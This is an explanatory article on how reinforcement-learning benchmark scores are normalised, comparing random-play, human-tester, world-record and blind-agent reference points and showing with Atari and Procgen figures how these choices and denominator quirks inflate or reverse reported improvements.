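# Normalising reinforcement learning benchmark scores: how the choice of reference baseline shapes reported improvements

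## Why scores from different environments need a common scale

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers usually test a new algorithm on dozens of tasks, often video games, each with its own scoring system. Score normalisation puts the results on one scale by comparing each score with reference points, such as the scores of random play and a practised human. Researchers can then average the results across tasks and report the percentage by which one algorithm outperforms another. That percentage depends on the reference points they choose as well as on the algorithms.

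### Agents, episodes and scores

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is the task in which it acts. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes their interaction as a loop. The agent receives an observation, such as a picture of the game screen, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The loop repeats until the episode ends, for instance because the game is over, and the agent starts again from an initial state.

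Much of the testing uses *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), a software package built around games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. The reward at each step is typically the change in the game's score since the last step, so the rewards of an episode add up to the final score. An agent's raw score is this total, averaged over episodes. Many agents give later rewards less weight than earlier ones while they learn, but the raw score counts every reward in full.

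A training run is one complete course of learning, from an untrained agent to a finished one. Chance enters at many points, so two runs of the same algorithm on the same game can produce very different results. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained each algorithm five times per game; Bellemare and colleagues did so thirty times. A suite is a fixed set of environments on which researchers test one algorithm. The best-known Atari suite has 57 games. Feigenbaum and colleagues used a smaller suite of 26 games, which allows an agent only about two hours of play in each.

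The word "baseline" has two meanings in reinforcement learning. Policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly towards whatever earned more reward, often subtract a baseline from the reward total before each adjustment. This baseline is usually an estimate of the reward the agent would have collected from its present situation anyway. Researchers call the remainder the advantage, and *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) mentions its use in reducing the variance of policy-gradient updates, which makes them less erratic. This kind of baseline is part of training and is unrelated to how results are reported.

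In reported results, a baseline is any agent, person or fixed number that a score is compared with. Researchers use the term loosely. Bellemare and colleagues used it for programs that press buttons and learn nothing, while Lintunen and Machado use it for complete learning algorithms that compete with their own. A baseline may mark the bottom of the scale (the zero reference) or the score that counts as 1, or 100% (the target reference). It may also be the competitor that a paper reports improving on (the rival).

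### How far apart Atari scores lie

Pong is a table-tennis game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent gains a point when its opponent misses the ball and loses one when it misses, and that the first side to reach 21 wins. Episode scores therefore stay between −21 and 21. In Freeway, the player crosses a busy road as many times as possible before time runs out, and good agents manage about 33 crossings. Atlantis scores run into the hundreds of thousands.

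Wang and colleagues, who introduced the dueling network, published raw scores for all 57 games. The table gives the scores in five of those games for random play, a human tester and two learning algorithms from 2015: double DQN and the dueling network.

| Game | Random play | Human | Double DQN | Dueling network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 29.6 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
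| Atlantis | 12,850.0 | 29,028.1 | 106,056.0 | 382,572.0 |
| Skiing | −17,098.1 | −4,336.9 | −9,021.8 | −8,857.4 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 129.7 | 103.0 |

Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, found that scores across the 57 games differ by many orders of magnitude, and traced this to the product of three factors: the size of a single reward, how often rewards come, and how long an episode lasts. Their method rescales the errors from which the agent learns. This differs from rescaling a finished score for publication, although both are called normalisation.

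A plain average of raw scores over Pong, Freeway and Atlantis is 35,370 for double DQN and 127,531 for the dueling network (own calculation). By this measure the dueling network is more than three times as good, even though it scored zero on Freeway. The average is practically the Atlantis score divided by three, because the other two games barely affect it. The zero on Freeway lowers the dueling network's average by only 11 points, and the difference between the worst possible game of Pong and a perfect one changes the average by only 14.

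Newer agents make the imbalance worse. In *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026), the ULD agent scores 556,845 on Atlantis, 32 on Freeway and 17 on Pong, so Atlantis supplies 99.99% of the total (own calculation). The 95% confidence interval for the Atlantis score over ten training runs is 469,425 to 660,043. The three-game average differs by more than 63,000 points between the two ends of that interval, which is far more than any possible change in Pong or Freeway could contribute.

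One way to compare algorithms without a common scale is to count the games each one wins. Bellemare and colleagues did this for five learning algorithms, using a statistical test on each game. They found, for example, that BASS beat DISCO on 48 games and lost on 5. Such a count avoids the problem of different units, but it ignores the size of each win, and they warned that it tends to magnify small differences. Measuring how much better one algorithm is than another across games requires a common scale.

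### The first proposals

Bellemare and colleagues stated what such a scale ought to achieve. Ideally, if an algorithm has the same normalised score on two games, it plays both of them equally well. This is a demanding standard, since it presupposes some sense in which a given game of Pong is as good as a given game of Atlantis, and they offered it as an ideal that their own schemes only approached. All of those schemes share one form. For each game one picks a low score r_min and a high score r_max, and converts a raw score s into

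z = (s − r_min) / (r_max − r_min).

What distinguishes the schemes is where the two numbers come from.

The simplest normalisation uses only an agent that picks its actions at random. It sets r_min to 0 and r_max to the absolute value of the random agent's average score, so every score is divided by that value. On Freeway this produces absurdly large scores, because a random agent almost never gets across the road and its average is close to 0. Learning agents with 10 to 20 crossings end up with normalised scores in the thousands. The best of the five learners averaged 19.1 crossings, which would become a normalised score of 1,000 if the random agent averaged about 0.019, or one crossing in some 52 episodes (own calculation). If the random agent had crossed twice as often, every learner's normalised score on Freeway would have been half as large, even though the learners played no differently.

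Asteroids has the opposite problem. Random play scores 1,526.7 points there, while the five learners scored between 590.7 and 907.3, so their normalised scores were all below 1. That is fair, since all five played worse than chance. But Asteroids would have almost no effect on an average over the two games, because Freeway's normalised scores are in the thousands.

Bellemare and colleagues identified a second defect. The scheme is not translation invariant, so adding the same constant to every score in a game changes the normalised result. In Pong, random play averaged −20.9 and the best learner −19.0, which gives normalised scores of −1 and −0.91. If the game's makers had added 21 to every final score, making the worst result 0, the same play would give normalised scores of 1 for the random agent and about 20 for the learner (own calculation).

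Their next scheme replaced the single random agent with 37 simple agents: the random agent, 18 that each repeated a different joystick action for a whole episode, and 18 that took a fixed action 95% of the time and a random one otherwise. The lowest and highest scores among the 37 became r_min and r_max, so a normalised score above 1 means that the agent outperformed all of these simple strategies. The scheme also makes the normalised scores on Freeway less extreme. The best simple agent there scored 22.5, more than any of the learners, and the best learner's 19.1 becomes 0.85 if the lowest simple agent scored 0 (own calculation).

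The scheme doesn't work for games in which all 37 simple agents do badly. In the shooting game Zaxxon, the best of them averaged 2.0 points, while a learner called LSH averaged 3,365.1. Dividing by the simple agents' range of 0 to 2 gives LSH a normalised score of nearly 1,700 on this one game (own calculation).

How much that matters depends on the aggregate, the single number that summarises a suite. The mean is the sum of the normalised scores divided by the number of games. The median is the middle score when the scores are sorted, or the average of the middle two if their number is even. With 55 games, the Zaxxon result alone adds about 31 to LSH's mean, but it can shift the median by at most one place in the order. In Bellemare and colleagues' results, LSH looked far superior to the other learners on the mean only because of Zaxxon.

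"The Arcade Learning Environment: An Evaluation Platform for General Agents" also tests a range taken from the competing algorithms and considers adding human players to the set of references. It cautions that people often play without trying to maximise the score, and that they bring knowledge of the world that a general-purpose agent lacks.

### Random play and a human tester

The convention that prevailed compares scores with a human's. In February 2015 a DeepMind team led by Volodymyr Mnih published the deep Q-network, or DQN, an algorithm that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) gives the team's formula: 100 × (DQN score − random play score) / (human score − random play score). Random play scores 0%, and a professional games tester playing under controlled conditions scores 100%. DQN scored more than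 75% on over half of the games. Readers who had never seen Zaxxon could understand a result in this form, which probably helped the convention spread as much as its arithmetic did.

Normalising by human scores also improves the arithmetic. The formula subtracts the random score in both the numerator and the denominator, so a constant added to every Pong score cancels out. On Freeway the divisor is now 29.6, the human score minus a random score of 0, and no longer depends on a few lucky crossings. The change is largest on Zaxxon, where LSH scored 3,365.1 points. Normalising by the range of the 37 simple agents gave almost 1,700. With the random and human scores that Wang and colleagues list, 32.5 and 9,173.3, the result is 0.36 (own rough calculation, as the two papers tested under different conditions).

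Random play and average human performance are still used as baselines eleven years later. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists raw and human-normalised scores side by side. One agent's raw score of 18.4 on Pong becomes 1.11, its 30.8 on Freeway becomes 1.04, and its 54,950 on Atlantis becomes 2.6. Across these three games, the largest raw score is about 3,000 times the smallest, but the largest normalised score is two and a half times the smallest. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Mnih's team with the measure. Feigenbaum and colleagues (November 2026) also set random play at 0 and average human performance at 1.

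The reference scores have also stayed the same. Lu and colleagues took theirs from the 2015 paper, and Lintunen and Machado took their human scores from a later one, but for Pong both use −20.7 and 14.6, the same figures that Wang and colleagues printed. Comparisons made in 2026 therefore still use one set of human games from more than a decade ago.

A shared pair of references does not make the games count equally. Feigenbaum and colleagues point out that Breakout, Boxing and Krull are fairly easy for learning agents, and that very high human-normalised scores on such games inflate the mean. ULD has a mean of 2.54, about two and a half times the human level, but a median of 0.96, just below that level.

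### Zero reference, target reference and rival

A reported normalised improvement depends on the zero reference, the target reference and the rival algorithm chosen for comparison. ULD's 556,845 points on Atlantis show the effect of each choice (own calculations throughout). With random play as the zero reference and the human tester as the target reference, ULD's normalised score is 33.6. Using 0 points as the zero reference instead lowers it to 19.2, because random play already earns 12,850 points in this game. If random play remains the zero reference but the target reference is Rainbow, an extension of DQN that scored 80,837 in the same set of tests, the normalised score is 8.0. The choice of rival matters even without normalisation, since ULD's raw score is 6.9 times that of Rainbow and 76 times that of DQN.

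## How the normalised score and the relative gain are calculated

With a for an agent's raw score in one environment, r for the zero reference and t for the target reference, Bellemare and colleagues' formula for the normalised score becomes

z = (a − r) / (t − r).

The normalised score is the agent's gain over the zero reference divided by the reference gap, which is the target's gain over the same zero reference. For the game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues list 68.4 points for random play, 42,054.7 for the human tester and 16,452.7 for double DQN. Double DQN therefore gained 16,384.3 points over random play, against a reference gap of 41,986.3, which gives a human-normalised score of 0.39, or 39% (own calculation). The dueling network scored 50,254.2 points, or 1.195 when normalised. An agent that does worse than the zero reference has a negative score.

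*Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) first sets r and t to the lowest and highest possible scores in a game, so every result falls between 0 and 1. It then uses human scores, because the limits of the scoring range don't show how far an algorithm is from average human play.

### Why units and offsets cancel

Suppose that a game's designers multiply every reward by a positive constant c and add a constant d to every final score. Each score x becomes cx + d. The two references come from the same game, so they change in the same way, and the new normalised score is

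z′ = [(ca + d) − (cr + d)] / [(ct + d) − (cr + d)] = c(a − r) / c(t − r) = z.

The constant d cancels inside each bracket, and c cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so z does not depend on the size of a game's points or the score at which the game starts counting.

The shift has to be the same for every episode to leave z unchanged. Adding a constant to the reward at every step adds more to a long episode than to a short one. If an agent survives longer than the human, its score would rise by more than the human's, and z would change even though the agent played no differently.

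The formula also works when c is negative, so it can handle quantities for which lower is better. If a random driver needs 100 seconds for a lap, a human 60 and an agent 50, then z = (50 − 100) / (60 − 100) = 1.25.

Dividing one raw score by another is simpler, but the ratio changes when the same number is added to both scores, though not when both are multiplied by the same number. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, point out that an environment with scores between 0 and 1 produces larger differences in this ratio than one with scores between 1,000 and 1,001. If two algorithms score 0.9 and 0.6, the ratio is 1.5, an advantage of 50%. Adding 1,000 to both scores reduces the ratio to 1.0003, an advantage of 0.03% (own calculation). With the ends of each range as references, the normalised scores are 0.9 and 0.6 in both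 environments.

An error in a reference score changes z more in some parts of the scale than in others. An agent that exactly matches the target has z = 1 whatever the zero reference is. Changing the target has no effect on z for an agent that exactly matches random play, since its z is always 0, but z is very sensitive to the target when it is far above 1. In Breakout, a game of knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball, random play scored 1.7, the human tester 30.5 and double DQN 418.5, which gives double DQN a z of 14.5. If the tester had scored three points more, z would have been 13.1 (own calculation).

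### Equal steps on the scale can differ in difficulty

Each raw point raises z by 1/(t − r), wherever on the scale the agent earns it. Reading z as a measure of skill therefore assumes that every point is equally hard to gain. Jordan and colleagues object to this assumption in the plain ratio, and their objection also applies to z. A rise from 0.8 to 0.89 counts the same as a rise from 0.9 to 0.99, although the second may be much harder. They mention Super Mario, where the score doesn't rise evenly as an agent learns to complete levels.

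In Pong, the same gain in normalised score can mean different things at the two ends of the scale. The reference gap is 35.3 points, so a tenth of a point always adds about 0.003 to the normalised score. An agent that moves from −20.7 to −20.6 has won one more rally in ten games, perhaps by luck. The dueling network's 21.0 against double DQN's 20.9 is also a difference of one rally in ten games, but 21 is the maximum score, so no further improvement is possible.

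A designer could also have scored the same game on a logarithmic scale. If the score in Seaquest were the logarithm of its present value, double DQN's human-normalised score would be about 85% instead of 39% (own calculation, treating each average as if it were a single episode's score), although the ranking of random play, double DQN and the human would stay the same. The percentage changes because each doubling of the score counts equally on the logarithmic scale, whereas each additional point counts equally on the ordinary one. The formula provides no basis for preferring either scale.

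Comparisons that use only the order of the scores, such as Bellemare and colleagues' counts of games won, avoid this choice. *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do machine-learning research, reports both a win rate and a normalised improvement. An agent's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other agents in which it gets the strictly better result, so rescaling the scores doesn't change it as long as their order stays the same.

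Jordan and colleagues describe another problem with using the ends of the scoring range as references. In their example, one environment has scores from −100 to 10 and random play gets about 0, while another has scores from 10 to 1,000 and random play gets about 20. Random play then has a normalised score of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.01 in the second (own calculation). Algorithms will therefore tend to look excellent in the first and very poor in the second, regardless of how close to optimal they are. Using random play as the zero reference gives it a score of 0 in both environments, but the middle of the scale may still be harder to reach in one than in the other.

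### Differences and ratios of normalised scores

Papers usually want to report an improvement over a rival. Let b be the rival's raw score, h the human's, and z_a and z_b the human-normalised scores of the agent and the rival. Subtracting one from the other gives

z_a − z_b = (a − b) / (h − r).

This difference is usually expressed in points, each a hundredth of the reference gap. *Short-to-Long* (2026) reports its results this way. Its agent, S2L-4, and an existing agent, scaled PQN, each trained four times on 57 Atari games. Each S2L-4 run was paired with a scaled PQN run that used the same random seed, the number that fixes a run's chance events. For each game, the paper subtracts the scaled PQN score from the S2L-4 score in each pair and takes the median of the four differences. S2L-4 scored higher on 40 games, and the median difference across all games was 0.049, or 4.9 points in its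 favour. Scores rose by more than one point on 36 games, fell by more than one point on 10, and changed by no more than that on the other 11.

Dividing one normalised score by the other gives a percentage change instead:

z_a / z_b − 1 = (a − b) / (b − r).

The human score cancels out, so the percentage improvement in human-normalised score on a single game does not depend on how well humans play. It is the agent's lead over the rival, as a percentage of the rival's own gain over random play, and it can be very large if the rival scored barely above random.

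*LLM-Explorer* (2025) shows how large the effect can be. The paper compares DQN with and without a language model guiding the agent's exploration, averaging over three seeds. On Alien, the average score rose from 245.46 to 268.44 and the human-normalised score from 0.26% to 0.59%, which the paper lists as an improvement of 126.92%. The raw score rose by 9.4%, and the normalised score by a third of a percentage point. Random play scores 227.8 on Alien in Wang and colleagues' table, so the relative gain is divided by DQN's margin over random play, which is less than 18 game points. With a divisor this small, rounding matters. The rounded normalised scores give the published figure, but the raw scores give about 130% (own calculations).

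The same table lists similar relative improvements for Hero (304.35%) and Freeway (292.73%). The human-normalised score rose by about 4 percentage points on Hero, from 1.38% to 5.58%, and by about 52 on Freeway, from 17.75% to 69.71%.

### The relative gain

Wang and colleagues compared the dueling network with double DQN by a measure that switches between the difference and the percentage change. This relative gain is

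(a − b) / (max(h, b) − r).

The denominator is the gain over random play of whichever did better, the human or the rival.

If the human beat the rival, max(h, b) is h. The relative gain is then (a − b) / (h − r), the difference between the two human-normalised scores. If the rival beat the human, max(h, b) is b, and the relative gain is (a − b) / (b − r), the percentage change in the rival's own gain over random play. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by h − r puts both cases into one line, provided that the human beat random play:

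relative gain = (z_a − z_b) / max(1, z_b).

When the rival does better than random play, the relative gain is either the difference or the percentage change, whichever is smaller in size. These are equal when the rival plays at human level, so the relative gain doesn't jump there. Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant or adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged, for the same reason as with z. Unlike z, it works only when higher scores are better, because otherwise the maximum would be the worse of the two scores.

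Wang and colleagues use the maximum because it keeps trivial changes from looking like large improvements when both algorithms play badly. In their example, an agent at 2% of human performance should not count as twice as good as one at 1%, and the relative gain in that case is one percentage point.

Their other reason concerns games in which the agents far outplay the human. In these games, a tiny difference between two algorithms can become a difference of hundreds of percent in human performance. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the human tester scored −16.4 and random play −18.6, a gap of only 2.2. Double DQN scored −5.5 and the dueling network 0.1, a difference of 5.6. Dividing this difference by the human's 2.2-point gap gives 255 percentage points of human-normalised score. The relative gain instead divides it by Double DQN's 13.1-point lead over random play, which gives 43% (own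 calculations).

The final paper is the safer source for the formula, because a January 2016 draft has the same denominator but prints a − r as the numerator. This was probably a misprint, since the draft says its bar chart shows by what percentage the dueling network outperforms double DQN, which fits only the final formula. For Breakout, where the dueling network scored 345.3 and double DQN scored 418.5, the draft's formula gives +82% and the final one gives −18%. Whenever the rival beats the human, the draft's result is exactly 100 percentage points too high. The draft's formula gives a negative result only for an agent that plays worse than chance.

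### Asteroids, Seaquest, Breakout and Tennis

Wang and colleagues' raw scores show how far the measures can differ. Each test episode began with up to 30 "no-op" actions, in which the agent does nothing, to vary the starting position.

| Game | Random play | Human | Double DQN | Dueling network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 719.1 | 47,388.7 | 734.7 | 2,837.7 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 16,452.7 | 50,254.2 |
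| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 418.5 | 345.3 |
| Tennis | −23.8 | −8.3 | −22.8 | 5.1 |

The next table expresses the change from double DQN to the dueling network in four ways (own calculations).

| Game | Change in raw score | Change in the rival's gain over random play | Difference in human-normalised score | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | +286% | +13,481% | +4.5 points | +4.5% |
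| Seaquest | +205% | +206% | +80.5 points | +80.5% |
| Breakout | −17.5% | −17.6% | −254 points | −17.6% |
| Tennis | −122% | +2,790% | +180 points | +180% |

On Asteroids, the dueling network scored 2,103 points more than double DQN, a 286% increase in the raw score. Double DQN had scored only 15.6 points more than random play, so dividing the 2,103 points by that margin gives an improvement of about 13,500%. Both algorithms scored far below the human tester, who scored more than 46,000 points above random play. Dividing by the human's margin instead gives a relative gain of 4.5%.

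The dueling network made a real advance on Seaquest by any of the four measures. Double DQN scored 39% of the human level and the dueling network nearly 120%. Because Double DQN scored below the human, the relative gain is the difference between these two percentages, about 80%, even though the dueling network scored above the human.

The human score is a poor baseline for Breakout because both algorithms scored more than ten times as much as the human tester. The dueling network scored 73.2 points less than double DQN. That difference is about two and a half times the human's gain over random play, so the dueling network's human-normalised score is 254 percentage points lower. Dividing the same difference by double DQN's own gain over random play, 416.8 points, gives a loss of about 18%. A reader who saw only the human-normalised figure might think that the agent's performance had collapsed.

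In Tennis, where scores can be negative, the raw percentage change has the wrong sign. The dueling network raised the score by 27.9, going from losing almost every point to winning more than it lost. Dividing that rise by the starting score of −22.8 gives −122%, while dividing it by the human's gain of 15.5 over random play gives a relative gain of +180%.

If the two algorithms swap roles on Tennis, the relative gain changes from 180% to about −97%. The rival is now the dueling network, which beat the human, so the denominator grows from 15.5 to 28.9. Ordinary percentages are also asymmetric, since a price that rises by 100% only has to fall by 50% to return to its old level. The relative gain of an agent that plays no worse than random can't fall below −100%, but it has no upper limit.

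The lopsidedness disappears when both algorithms score below the human, as on Asteroids, where swapping them changes the gain from 4.5% to −4.5%. In other cases it can distort a summary. If a suite had two games scored like Tennis and each algorithm won one of them by the same scores, each would have an average relative gain of about 42% over the other (own calculation).

Dividing each gain or loss by the largest one possible keeps the result between −1 and 1. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022), a paper on explaining the decisions of image classifiers, does this for scores between 0 and 1. It divides a gain by the distance from the older method's score to 1, and a loss by the older method's score. This requires a known maximum, which most Atari games lack. In Pong, where the maximum is 21, a step from 20.9 to 21.0 would count as an improvement of 100%,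 while its relative gain is 0.24% (own calculations).

### Small, zero and negative denominators

All of these measures are divisions, and each becomes unreliable when its denominator comes close to zero or changes sign.

The plain percentage change, (a − b) / b, has the wrong sign when the rival's raw score b is negative and is undefined when b is zero. *Prioritized Sequence Experience Replay* (Brittain, Bertram and colleagues, 2019) used it to compare two ways of choosing which past experiences an agent learns from, PSER and PER, so that the comparison could cover 60 Atari games, including five with no human score. On Skiing, PSER scored −9,807.1 and PER −8,343.3. PSER did worse, but the printed formula gives +17.5%. On Pitfall, PSER improved on PER's −8.8 by scoring 0.0, but the formula gives −100%. On Freeway, both scored zero, so the result is undefined (own calculations). With random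 play and the human score as references, the relative gain is −11.5% on Skiing, +0.1% on Pitfall and 0% on Freeway.

Subtracting the random score shifts the problem of a near-zero denominator to rivals that play at about chance level. If random play on Asteroids had scored 16 points more, double DQN would have been 0.4 points below it. As a percentage of double DQN's gain over random play, the dueling network's improvement would have changed from about 13,500% to a loss of more than 500,000%, even though neither algorithm's score had changed. The relative gain would still have been 4.5%.

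An error in copying a reference score can have a similar effect. Brittain and colleagues give the random-play score for Asteroids as −719.1, while Wang and colleagues give it as 719.1. PER scored 905.6 in that game and PSER scored 1,566.8. PSER's gain over random play is 41% larger than PER's with the negative reference and 355% larger with the positive one. The difference between their human-normalised scores is about 1.4 points with either reference (own calculations).

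Human-normalised scores fail when the human does no better than random play, as happened on Video Pinball in one of Wang and colleagues' sets of tests. Brittain and colleagues take the absolute value of the denominator, so that z = (a − r) / |h − r|. This changes nothing when the human beats random play. If random play scores 20, the human 10 and an agent 50, the ordinary formula gives the agent −3, while the absolute value gives +3, which has the right sign. But the human now has a score of −1, so 100% no longer stands for human performance. The absolute value also doesn't help when the gap between the human and random scores is small, and it gives the wrong sign for quantities where lower is better, such as lap times, which the ordinary formula handles correctly.

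*Absolute Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a different repair. It sets an older algorithm, TRPO, at 100% and divides each agent's gain over random play by TRPO's gain. If both algorithms do worse than random play, this ratio ranks them backwards. For example, if random play scores 100 points, TRPO 80 and an agent 90, the agent's ratio is −10 / −20 = 0.5, although it beat TRPO. In such cases the paper inverts the fraction, which gives the agent 2.

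Zhao and colleagues cover the other combinations of signs in an appendix. If both gains are positive, the ordinary ratio works. If only the agent's gain is negative, the result is negative, which they consider reasonable. They acknowledge that the formula is still wrong when the agent beats random play and TRPO does not, but say this never occurred in their Atari results.

The inverted fraction also gives misleading scores close to random play. In the example above, an agent with 99 points would score 20, or 2,000%, while still playing worse than chance. With two more points it would beat random play, but its score would drop to −20. If a human scores 200 in the same game, agents with 90, 99 and 101 points have relative gains over TRPO of 10%, 19% and 21%, which ranks them correctly (own calculations).

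Some measures instead set a lower limit on the denominator. The saliency-map paper replaces any denominator below a small positive number ε with ε. This prevents division by zero, but the size of the result depends on the choice of ε for scores near the limit. *FML-bench* divides by the distance between the theoretically best and worst values of a metric, such as 1 and 0 for accuracy, so a weak competitor cannot make the denominator small. It also counts every negative improvement as zero, so an agent that breaks a working program gets the same normalised improvement as one that leaves it unchanged.

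The relative gain needs none of these repairs as long as the human or the rival algorithm beats random play. Its denominator, max(h, b) − r, is then positive, so the gain has the same sign as a − b. This holds even when both algorithms score below chance, provided that the human scores above it. If neither the human nor the rival beats random play, the denominator is zero or negative, and the game needs a different target reference.

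## Choosing random play, human players or world records as reference points

In Atari tests, random play usually counts as 0, and either a human tester's score or the human world record counts as 100%. The test conditions affect all three scores.

### What counts as no skill

A random agent's score depends on the rules of the test. Mnih's team had their random agent choose a new action ten times a second, about as fast as a person can press the fire button, and repeat it until the next choice. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, remeasured random play under stricter rules, in which agents had all 18 joystick actions to choose from in every game and the emulator sometimes repeated an agent's previous action instead of taking the next one.

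In Atlantis, random play scored 22,188 points under these rules, compared with 12,850 in Wang and colleagues' table. Both papers give 29,028.1 as the human score. Using the higher random score shrinks the gap between random and human play from 16,178 points to 6,840 and raises the dueling network's normalised score from 22.9 to 52.7 (own calculation).

Even an unskilled player can do better than random play. In Freeway, random play scores 0, while the best of Bellemare and colleagues' 37 simple agents scored 22.5 by doing little more than repeating one joystick action. That is 76% of human performance (my calculation, which is rough because the test conditions differed).

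An agent that does nothing could also serve as the zero reference. Its score depends little on luck, but in some games it beats agents that try to play. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that random exploration in Pitfall and Tennis loses far more points than it wins, so agents learn to do nothing, for instance by never serving in Tennis, which gives a score of 0. Random play scores −23.8 in Tennis and the human −8.3, so a score of 0 becomes 154% of human performance. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) lists this percentage for Rainbow, which scored 0 in Tennis.

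Using inaction as the zero reference would cause worse problems in this game. The human would score below it, making the reference gap −8.3. Random play would then have a normalised score of 287%, while the dueling network, which beat the human, would have −61% (own calculation).

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) instead set the zero reference by training an agent with its observations masked out. Their suite, Procgen, has 16 game-like environments in which a program generates new levels, so that agents cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. The masked agent's score is meant to show how much reward is trivially achievable in each environment. An agent without memory that always receives the same blank image can learn only how often to take each action, so if training goes well, its score is about the best that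 fixed action probabilities can achieve.

In CoinRun, the player starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. The blind agent scores 5 out of a possible 10, presumably because running and jumping to the right is often enough. On a scale from the blind agent's score to the maximum, an agent that scores 7.5 has a normalised score of 0.5. If the scale started at 0 points, it would have 0.75 (own calculation).

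A blind agent would probably learn to keep moving forward in Freeway too. If it scored 22.5, as the best simple agent did, using that score as the baseline would raise double DQN's normalised score in that game from 1.1 to about 1.5 (own calculation).

Procgen has two difficulty settings, each with its own constants:

| Environment | Zero, easy | Zero, hard | Target, easy | Target, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
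| BigFish | 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| BossFight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13 | 13 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.5 | 2 | 12 | 13.4 |
| Chaser | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13 | 14.2 |
| Climber | 2 | 1 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| CoinRun | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Dodgeball | 1.5 | 1.5 | 19 | 19 |
| FruitBot | −1.5 | 5 | 32.4 | 27.2 |
| Heist | 3.5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Jumper | 3 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Leaper | 3 | 1.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Maze | 5 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Miner | 1.5 | 1.5 | 13 | 20 |
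| Ninja | 3.5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Plunder | 4.5 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| StarPilot | 2.5 | 1.5 | 64 | 35 |

For 11 environments, the target is the highest possible reward, which is easy to work out from the rules. For CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, Cobbe and colleagues generated many levels and averaged the highest reward available in each. For StarPilot and FruitBot, they used the score of an agent trained for a very long time.

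The normalisation constants have to match the difficulty setting. A score of 35 on hard StarPilot normalises to 1.0 with the hard constants but only 0.53 with the easy ones. On hard FruitBot, a blind agent's 5 points would normalise to 0.19 with the easy constants instead of 0 (own calculations).

### The human tester

The usual human target comes from the paper that introduced DQN. Mnih's team had a professional games tester practise each game for about two hours, then averaged the scores of about 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. The tester used the same emulator as the agents, with the sound off, and could not pause, save or reload a game.

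"Professional" describes the tester's job and does not imply mastery of these particular games. Toromanoff and colleagues call the resulting scores a beginner baseline.

Later papers often credit their human scores to Mnih's team even when the numbers differ from those in the DQN paper. The human score for Pong is 9.3 in that paper, but Wang and colleagues and Toromanoff and colleagues both list it as 14.6. Double DQN's score of 20.9 normalises to 139% of human performance with the first figure and 118% with the second (own calculation). Researchers should therefore state which table their reference scores come from.

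### Two ways to start a game

Atari games are deterministic in the standard emulator, so the same actions from the same starting point always produce the same game. An agent could score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. Researchers have used two protocols to vary the start.

Wang and colleagues considered starting each game with up to 30 no-op actions a weak test, because an agent may succeed without learning to handle unfamiliar situations. They also used human starts, a method from Nair and colleagues. For each game, they took 100 starting points from a human expert's play and let the agent continue from each for up to 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes. They counted only the rewards earned after the starting point.

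Each protocol has its own reference scores. In Alien with no-op starts, random play scored 227.8 and the human 7,127.7, a gap of 6,899.9 points. With human starts, random play scored 128.3 and the human 6,371.3, a gap of 6,243.0 points.

The protocol can change which algorithm scores higher. Wang and colleagues also tested a dueling network with prioritised replay, which learns more often from experiences it predicted badly. With no-op starts, its median human-normalised score was 172.1%, well above the plain dueling network's 151.5%. With human starts, the plain network scored slightly higher, at 117.1% compared with 115.3%. Both the agents' scores and the references changed between the tests, so the medians alone do not show how much each contributed to the reversal.

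### What happens when the two tables are mixed

Fiskus and Shaham (2025), in *Turning Sand to Gold*, credit their reference scores to Wang and colleagues, but their table appears to mix no-op and human starts. For Alien, it pairs a random score from no-op starts (227.8) with a human score from human starts (6,371.3). Comparing the table with the no-op scores in Wang and colleagues and in Fan suggests that 25 of the 57 games mix the protocols this way, 26 use human starts for both scores, and six use no-op starts for both (own count).

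Mixing random and human scores from different protocols can produce a reference gap that is correct for neither. In Alien, the mixed gap is 6,143.5 points, smaller than the correct gap for either protocol. The dueling network's no-op score of 4,461.4 normalises to 61% of human performance with the matching references and 69% with the mixed ones (own calculation).

The effect on a reported improvement can be far larger. Fiskus and Shaham tested SUFT, a term added to an agent's training loss. For each game, they divided DQN's gain over random play when trained with SUFT by its gain when trained without it. They averaged this ratio over the 32 games in which both gains were positive and got 2,427%, which their abstract presents as the largest improvement.

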